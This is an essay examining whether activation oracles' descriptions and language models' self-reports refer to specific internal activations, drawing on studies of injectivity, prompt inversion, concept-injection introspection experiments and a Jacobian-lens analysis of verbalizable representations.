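Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make recovering the text less useful to the oracle. They gave a language model some of the target's written reasoning, had it split the reasoning in two, and asked for a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score reached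 0.435 when they also trained the oracle on text the target had written, read five neighbouring layers and strengthened the inserted activations. They still call the gains in capability marginal.

One test gives the oracle activations for the same words taken from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Different answers would show that the oracle recovers more than those words, but it could still be recovering only text, because the earlier text differs too.

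A more direct test compares an oracle with a model that is given all the text the target has read. Bauer and colleagues asked oracles why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. On a scale up to 5, the original oracle scored 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last fifty. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it was asked the same question with the full text. This suggests that the activations helped, but only when the oracle had many of them. In another early experiment, however, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks with the text in place of the activations, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence, and they note that such a model might use the same activations internally, as the Llama control could.

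### Different prompts, different activations

Most of these studies treat describing the prompt as a failure to describe the activation. But if every prompt produced a different activation, a complete description of the prompt would also identify its activation.

We already know that a prompt determines its vector at a given layer and position, apart from rounding. The harder half is that no other prompt leads to the same vector, a property called injectivity. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that standard language models have it. Let r(s; θ) be the model's final vector at the last token of prompt s when its weights are θ. Their theorem states that, with probability one,

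s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

It has several conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every operation in the model is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, each with a step size between 0 and 1.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing in such a set. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and one prompt gives w² while another gives 2w. The results are equal only if w is 0 or 2, and a randomly drawn w is almost surely neither. For a real model, Nikolaou and colleagues show that at least one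 setting of the weights separates the two prompts, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. They then show that a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't shrink it to a set of measure zero. Training therefore doesn't create collisions that the initial weights avoided.

Exceptions are possible. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping them makes no difference to the result. Rounding also breaks the smoothness condition, and real computers always round. For Denamganaï's model, texts of about 3,300 tokens are already as numerous as the possible vectors, so some longer prompts must share one. (Counting gives no way of finding such a pair.)

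Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from encyclopaedia articles, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors for all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every token in the vocabulary to each prompt, one at a time, and found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

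Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt. It tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed vector at that position, then does the same for each later token. On 100 prompts of twenty tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2 Small, an older model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But SIPIT needs the vector at every position. The last vector alone determines the prompt in principle, but they leave efficient recovery from that vector to future work.

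*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only if we restrict their inputs. Some of their operations give different vectors the same result. For example, scaling (3, 4) and (6, 8) to a fixed length produces the same vector. Injectivity concerns the vectors that actual prompts produce, so a vector that researchers made by arithmetic, such as king − man + woman, may not have a prompt that produces it.

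### Does describing the cause pick out the effect?

Suppose a verbalizer wrote out the carrot couplet's first line exactly. If the theorem's idealisation holds, "the vector that this model computes from this text, at this layer and position" fits only one vector value. This is reference by address, which requires a prompt, a model, and a layer and position. The verbalizer would have supplied the prompt, and the reader would have to know the rest. Nikolaou and colleagues don't discuss reference, so this use of their theorem goes beyond their paper.

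Injectivity contributes less here than we might expect, because a prompt can serve as an activation's address even if other prompts produce the same vector. Injectivity rules out such other prompts, so "comes from this prompt" is as informative as a description of a vector value can be.

A description of a prompt isn't automatically a description of the activation it produces, even if prompts and activations match one to one. Similarly, a detailed account of a fingerprint may fit only one person's finger, and the police could use it to find him, but it describes ridges on skin. "The man who left this print" refers to the man because it adds the relation between him and the print. If we read an NLA text as an answer to the request to describe a vector, we can add a similar relation, so that "nonsense verse" means that the vector comes from nonsense verse, which is a claim about the activation's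 origin.

Like an address, the theorem works just as well for an untrained model with random weights, which has no plan to rhyme. So the fact that an activation determines its prompt isn't evidence of what the model has made of the prompt.

We can also keep the prompt fixed and change the model. A summary of the couplet stays true when a different model reads the couplet, although the activation is quite different. If a verbalizer's text is specific to the state, at least some of its claims should become false when the model changes.

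In practice, NLA texts are far from complete descriptions of a prompt. They replace names and invent quotations, and a summary that fits thousands of couplets doesn't determine one vector. SIPIT's guarantee also requires errors smaller than half the distance between the vectors for competing tokens, and a reconstruction that is typically about 22° off is unlikely to meet that requirement. A defender of reference by fit therefore can't use injectivity to show that the texts verbalizers actually write pick out particular activations.

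### Claims that the transcript leaves open

Denamganaï gives a definition that helps sort the claims in a verbalizer's text. It concerns forward passes. A forward pass π is one complete run of the computation, including the weights and the input conversation. Let A(π) be the set of all claims that are true of π, and let X(π) be the evidence that an observer gets from it, such as the transcript or one activation. If the evidence is x, the claims it settles are

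A_X(x) = ⋂ {A(π′) : X(π′) = x}.

Evidence settles a claim if the claim is true of every forward pass that would have given the same evidence. The couplet's first line settles that the text mentions a carrot. But another model could read the same line and plan to end the couplet with "habit", so the line doesn't settle that this model plans to end it with "rabbit".

Someone who has both the transcript and an activation can settle every claim that the transcript alone settles, and perhaps more. The activation can therefore give her an advantage only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Denamganaï's own ranking experiments couldn't have revealed such an advantage, because the transcript settled every claim that distinguished the true accounts from the false ones. The fact-retrieval tasks used by Li and colleagues have a similar weakness, since a reader who knows the answer needs only the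 prompt.

How much an activation settles beyond the transcript depends on which forward passes we count as possible, a choice Denamganaï doesn't discuss. If we count only passes of one known, unaltered model, the transcript determines every activation, so an activation could save an observer work but couldn't settle anything new. If we count passes of every possible model, the transcript settles only claims about the text, but an activation also settles very little, because another model could produce the same list of numbers and use it for something else. The definition is most useful between these extremes, when we compare a model with retrained or altered versions of itself, in which similar activations probably play similar roles. The secret-word experiments make this kind of comparison, and Denamganaï counts claims about the secret words among those that an activation settles and a transcript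 doesn't.

People can also guess things that the text doesn't settle. The couplet's first line doesn't determine the rhyme, but a good reader might guess "rabbit" most of the time, and so might a verbalizer that had recovered the line. A correct claim about the plan is therefore only weak evidence that the verbalizer decoded the plan from the activation. The best test claims are ones that the transcript neither settles nor makes easier to guess.

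There is already some evidence that the descriptions depend on the activation and not only on the prompt. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied Patchscopes to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed with the layer, from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The prompt was the same, so the changes must have come from the vectors. A claim that the model has not yet identified the person describes a state at one layer, and a summary of the prompt could not replace it. But later computation may have produced "Great Britain" by filling in what an incomplete vector lacked, so the example does not show that the descriptions are accurate.

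Denamganaï proposes to create such cases deliberately. Researchers would keep the transcript fixed and steer the model by adding a vector that represents one of two personas. An observer with only the transcript would have to guess the persona and would be right half the time, so any verbalizer that did reliably better would have to be using the activation. A second option is to put the persona in the model's instructions and remove those instructions from the transcript the observer sees. This is more natural, but the persona is then part of the input, and a verbalizer might succeed by recovering the missing text. A third option is to retrain the model to have the persona, which comes closest to the cases people worry about.

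Researchers could apply the same approach to the couplet. If they steered the model towards "mouse" without using the NLA, and the verbalizer's text for a later token then mentioned a mouse, neither the first line nor a good guess at the rhyme would explain the mention. They would have to check separately that the model would now write "mouse", for example by letting it finish the couplet several times, and that steering hadn't pushed the activations far outside the range on which the verbalizer was trained.

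## Whether a model can refer to its own present state

When a user asks a model what it is thinking about and the model writes "this state of mine has to do with bread", no researcher has chosen an activation for the words to describe. If the words refer to a state, something in the model itself has to connect them to that state.

People seem to have such a connection to their own states. Someone can refer to her headache as "this headache" without a description that fits only that headache, and she still refers to it if she is wrong about its cause. If a model's words can refer to anything, they might refer to its own state in the same way, even if they don't describe it uniquely or correctly.

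### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In one, ants crossing some sand happen to trace out the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a friend named Luke texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

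One reason to compare a model to the ants is that a model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple, and the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke is in nearly the same position with the name "Peano". They suppose he learned it from a single false sentence, so he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history, so the model's lack of experience needn't prevent its own words from referring.

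Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. A model might not belong to the linguistic community in the right way, for example because it can't intend to use words as others do. They think a very simple intention would be enough, since young children refer to things without thinking about reference, but they leave open whether models have even that. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words.

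Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history isn't enough to give it a reference. In Kripke's account, each person who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference, so the history already includes intentions. Ostertag also argues that a bare causal history doesn't explain why a word refers to one thing and not another. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. History explains why our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because our ancestors never came across XYZ, but it doesn't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen, since every encounter with water was also an encounter with oxygen.

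Ostertag considers the answer that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists also use "water" for the impure water they drink, and what they count as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. Speakers would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to explain how they do so without relying on the beliefs and abilities that the appeal to history was supposed to replace.

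This shows that history alone is not enough, but models' words could still refer. A defender could combine history with the inferences that speakers draw. People infer that something is wet from "this is water" but not from "this is oxygen", and a model can learn that difference from text. History would then rule out XYZ as what "water" refers to, and the inferences would rule out oxygen. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had suitable intentions or if reference didn't depend on deferring to other speakers, though he doubts that either condition holds.

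### A new state has no history of use

"Peano" is a favourable case because people used the name long before any model did. An activation, however, is created during a run, and usually nobody has referred to it before. Past use of the words "this" and "state" establishes only the rules for using them. On Kaplan's account, "this" also needs a demonstration, which past use can't provide.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, make a related objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. The argument covers names and words for natural kinds, they write, but not words such as "I", "here" and "now", which depend on the speaker's situation. They ask where a language model is, such that "here" could refer to its location. (They go further and deny that models or their words refer to anything, because they think that only people with intentions do.)

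Their question may be easier to answer for internal states than for places. A model computes each word of its answer at some position in the text, so "this state" could mean the state at that position, much as "now" means the time of speaking. But the model has a different vector at that position in every layer, and this rule doesn't determine which one "this state" refers to. "Mine" is also unclear, since it could refer to the weights, the current run, or the character the model plays in the conversation. Baggio and Murphy suggest that such characters might be better candidates than models for membership of a linguistic community.

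Ostertag's problem about oxygen also applies here, although he doesn't discuss activations. The causes of a model writing "this state" include a whole vector, the directions that add up to it, and the vectors at other layers and positions, so causal history alone doesn't determine which of them the phrase refers to.

Self-report has the advantage of distinguishing between duplicate states in different runs. If the model writes "this state" during Monday's run of the couplet, no state in Tuesday's run can have caused those words. The model doesn't need to know which day it is, just as someone who has lost track of the date can still say "today". The remaining difficulty is to single out one state within a run, which requires at least that the model's words depend on its states in some suitable way.

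### Adding a vector and asking about it

Ordinary conversation can't show whether they do, because models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changes a model's state in a known way and checks whether its answers change to match. He calls the method *concept injection*. For the word "bread", it works like this:

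1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activation just before it answers. Subtract the average activation for other words, which leaves a vector that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing throughout the answer.
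4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey counts an answer as evidence of introspection only if it meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: the description of the state is true.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on what it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- *Internality*: this influence doesn't pass through text that the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning bread could infer from its own words that something is wrong.
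- *Metacognitive representation*: the model has registered that it is in the state, and the state isn't simply pushing it to say "bread".

Reference by fit requires accuracy, among other things. Grounding resembles reference by link but is stricter, because a crate's label can be about the crate even if it would have read the same whatever was inside.

The last criterion is hard to test, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. He tests it indirectly by first asking the model whether it notices a thought, and then asking what the thought is. A tendency to say "bread" would not by itself lead the model to answer yes to the first question.

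He tested fifty randomly chosen words on nine Claude models. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent and said that the model had noticed a thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. This result matters as much as the success rate, because a model that always claimed to notice a thought would appear to detect every injection. Some versions trained to avoid refusals did make many false claims. Models without the later training that turns them into assistants did no better overall than their rate of false claims would predict.

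Several controls address simpler explanations. The vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that they don't just bias it toward yes. Lindsey also told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the word without claiming to detect a thought. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model noticed any of them, and even then it noticed only 9%.

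Failures were far more common than successes. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting a thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The injected state influenced the answer even though the model's report about it was false. Results also depended on how the question was worded. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of fifty answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even in successful answers, he considers only the detection of a thought and the identification of the concept verified. The model's remarks about how intense the thought feels may be invented.

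### An injected thought or just an unusual state

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection. The model must have *privileged access*, meaning that it couldn't give the same report from the input alone. The report must also come from a *second-order* representation, one that represents another internal state as a state. They accept that concept injection meets the first condition, since the added vector isn't in the prompt. But they object that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which the model detected.

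To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and had to mention it in every response, but the researchers did not change its activations. When Gemma-3-27B had to answer either that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, it reported an injected thought on 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of gaslight trials.

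They then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one of their two prompts.

| What the researchers did | Answer: injected thought | Answer: manipulated prompt | Answer: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| added a vector | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| used the gaslight prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

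The models answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a gaslight prompt, so their answers aren't random. But they also answered "manipulated prompt" more often after an injection than after a manipulated prompt. If the three kinds of trial were equally frequent, "injected thought" would be right about 58% of the time and "manipulated prompt" about 32%, the latter slightly worse than guessing. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive only to irregularity in general.

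That is a good reason not to take detection alone as evidence that a model recognises an intervention. It is less clear how far the result applies to Claude, which they couldn't test. In the main version of their experiment, Llama-3.1-70B reported injections most accurately at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. Activations in the first few layers mostly reflect the current token, so changing them is rather like changing the input, which may have made the two conditions harder to tell apart.

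Lindsey also has some evidence that Claude models keep injected concepts and text separate. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models did better than chance at both naming the concept and repeating the sentence exactly. But he didn't ask them where the concept had come from, and he says anomaly detection might explain his main result.

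Singh and colleagues also re-examined studies in which a model sees texts with labels based on its own activations and must predict the labels of new texts. Simple classifiers that received only the initial token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models. In one of these studies, the prompts contradicted a fact that the model had learned, such as the capital of France, and the labels measured how strongly its internal states favoured the learned fact. A classifier that received only the embeddings for the subject and the false answer, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama-3-70B. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 57% and 48%. In another of these tasks, Singh and colleagues based the labels on an arbitrary direction in the activations, and the models did little better than always choosing the most common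 label. These tasks therefore don't show that a model has access to anything beyond the input.

Research related to activation oracles has found that models explain their own activations better than other models can. Singh and colleagues attribute this advantage to architecture, since a model's layers already work with vectors in that model's format, while another model must first learn to translate them. We would expect the advantage even if the model had no special way of inspecting itself.

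This seems right about introspection, but reference by link may not require it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length. The rule could be reliable without monitoring the state as a state. Similarly, when a smoke alarm plays a recorded voice saying "There is smoke in this room", we readily take "this room" to refer to the room where the alarm hangs, although the alarm has no representation of itself or the room. The people who made and installed the alarm set up that connection. A model's words might refer to its state in this derivative way even if the model itself doesn't refer to anything.

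### What a model can put into words

A model that can report on its state may still be able to report on only part of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a method for finding that part, the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to an activation would change the model's final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ, and apply it to an activation h:

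lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top tokens are those that h would make the model more likely to write, now or later, in an average context.

Averaging across prompts makes a representation *verbalizable* in the paper's sense, meaning ready to be put into words if the occasion arises. Suppose a small change to an activation raises the score for "bread" by 0.5 in a recipe and by 0.1 in an essay. With only those two prompts, the method would use the average, 0.3. The method is designed to remove effects specific to one context, so the resulting words describe what an activation has in common with many others.

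The method gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers call the activations that combine a small number of these directions the *J-space*. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, the J-space makes up less than 10% of Claude's activity and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. Claude is less able to report on the rest of its activity.

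In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. "Soccer" topped the lens's list just before Claude answered "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Claude's report therefore depends on the pattern, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires.

Another experiment shows that such a report can be true of only part of the model's state. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" pattern in the J-space with "French". Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The report matched the J-space, while other parts of the model's state still encoded the text as Spanish. If "my state" means the whole activation, the report was at best true of a small part of it.

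These limits make reference by fit harder. If each of 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary were equally likely to top the list, naming the top token would narrow a trillion activations to about ten million. A list of several dozen words could narrow them much further, though the words would overlap in topic. Reference by link is less affected, because a person can refer to a crate without knowing most of its contents.

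(The lens itself also misses concepts that take more than one token, so some of what Claude can report may lie outside the J-space as the researchers measured it.)

### Detecting a kind of state and referring to one occurrence

A birdwatcher who hears singing in a wood can say that a nightingale is nearby without having a particular bird in mind. There might be three nightingales. Similarly, a model could correctly report that a thought about bread is present without referring to any particular occurrence of that thought.

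The injection experiments test the first of these abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints a full prompt for the task, which asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about, but not which occurrence the model has detected. The researchers change the trial number only to get several answers under the same injection, so "Trial 7" needn't follow six earlier trials that the model could remember.

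Lindsey adds the vector at every token from just before the question to the end of the answer, so there is no single altered activation for the answer to be about. If that span is eighty tokens, he alters eighty activations at one layer, and the effects carry over into later layers. "The injected thought" is best understood as referring to the vector he added each time, which is a repeatable value rather than an occurrence.

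The phrase also comes from the researcher, whose prompt introduces "thoughts" as a word for patterns in the model's activations. The model adopts the word, much as Luke adopts "Peano". If the model's phrase refers to the added vector, the prompt may be the main reason it does. On a trial without an injection, the phrase has nothing to refer to.

Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues that is even further from singular reference. Plunkett and colleagues trained two models to make choices according to randomly selected preferences, such as how much the size of a flat should matter. The models' reports of these preferences correlated with their choices (r = 0.54 and 0.50), although nobody had told them the preferences in words. But such a preference lasts across many runs, so an accurate report of it needn't be about any present state.

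Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing reference to an occurrence. He asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. It more often accepted the word as intended if he had injected "bread" into the activations for the original sentence. Injecting a different word there, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, didn't have the same effect.

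So the model's answer about one past event depended on its states before that event, not just on whether the concept was present somewhere in the conversation. But the injection covered the whole sentence, and the question already specified the event, so the result doesn't show that the model could single out an activation at one token.

A direct test would vary only the position. Researchers could have a model read ten identical lines, inject the concept "bread" during one of them, and ask which line it was. A model that detected only the kind of thought would be right 10% of the time. Lindsey didn't run this test. A model that passed could distinguish one stretch of its processing from others like it, which Evans requires for thinking about a particular thing. But an answer such as "the thought during line four" would identify the state by its position, so the test wouldn't show whether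 "this state" can refer on its own.
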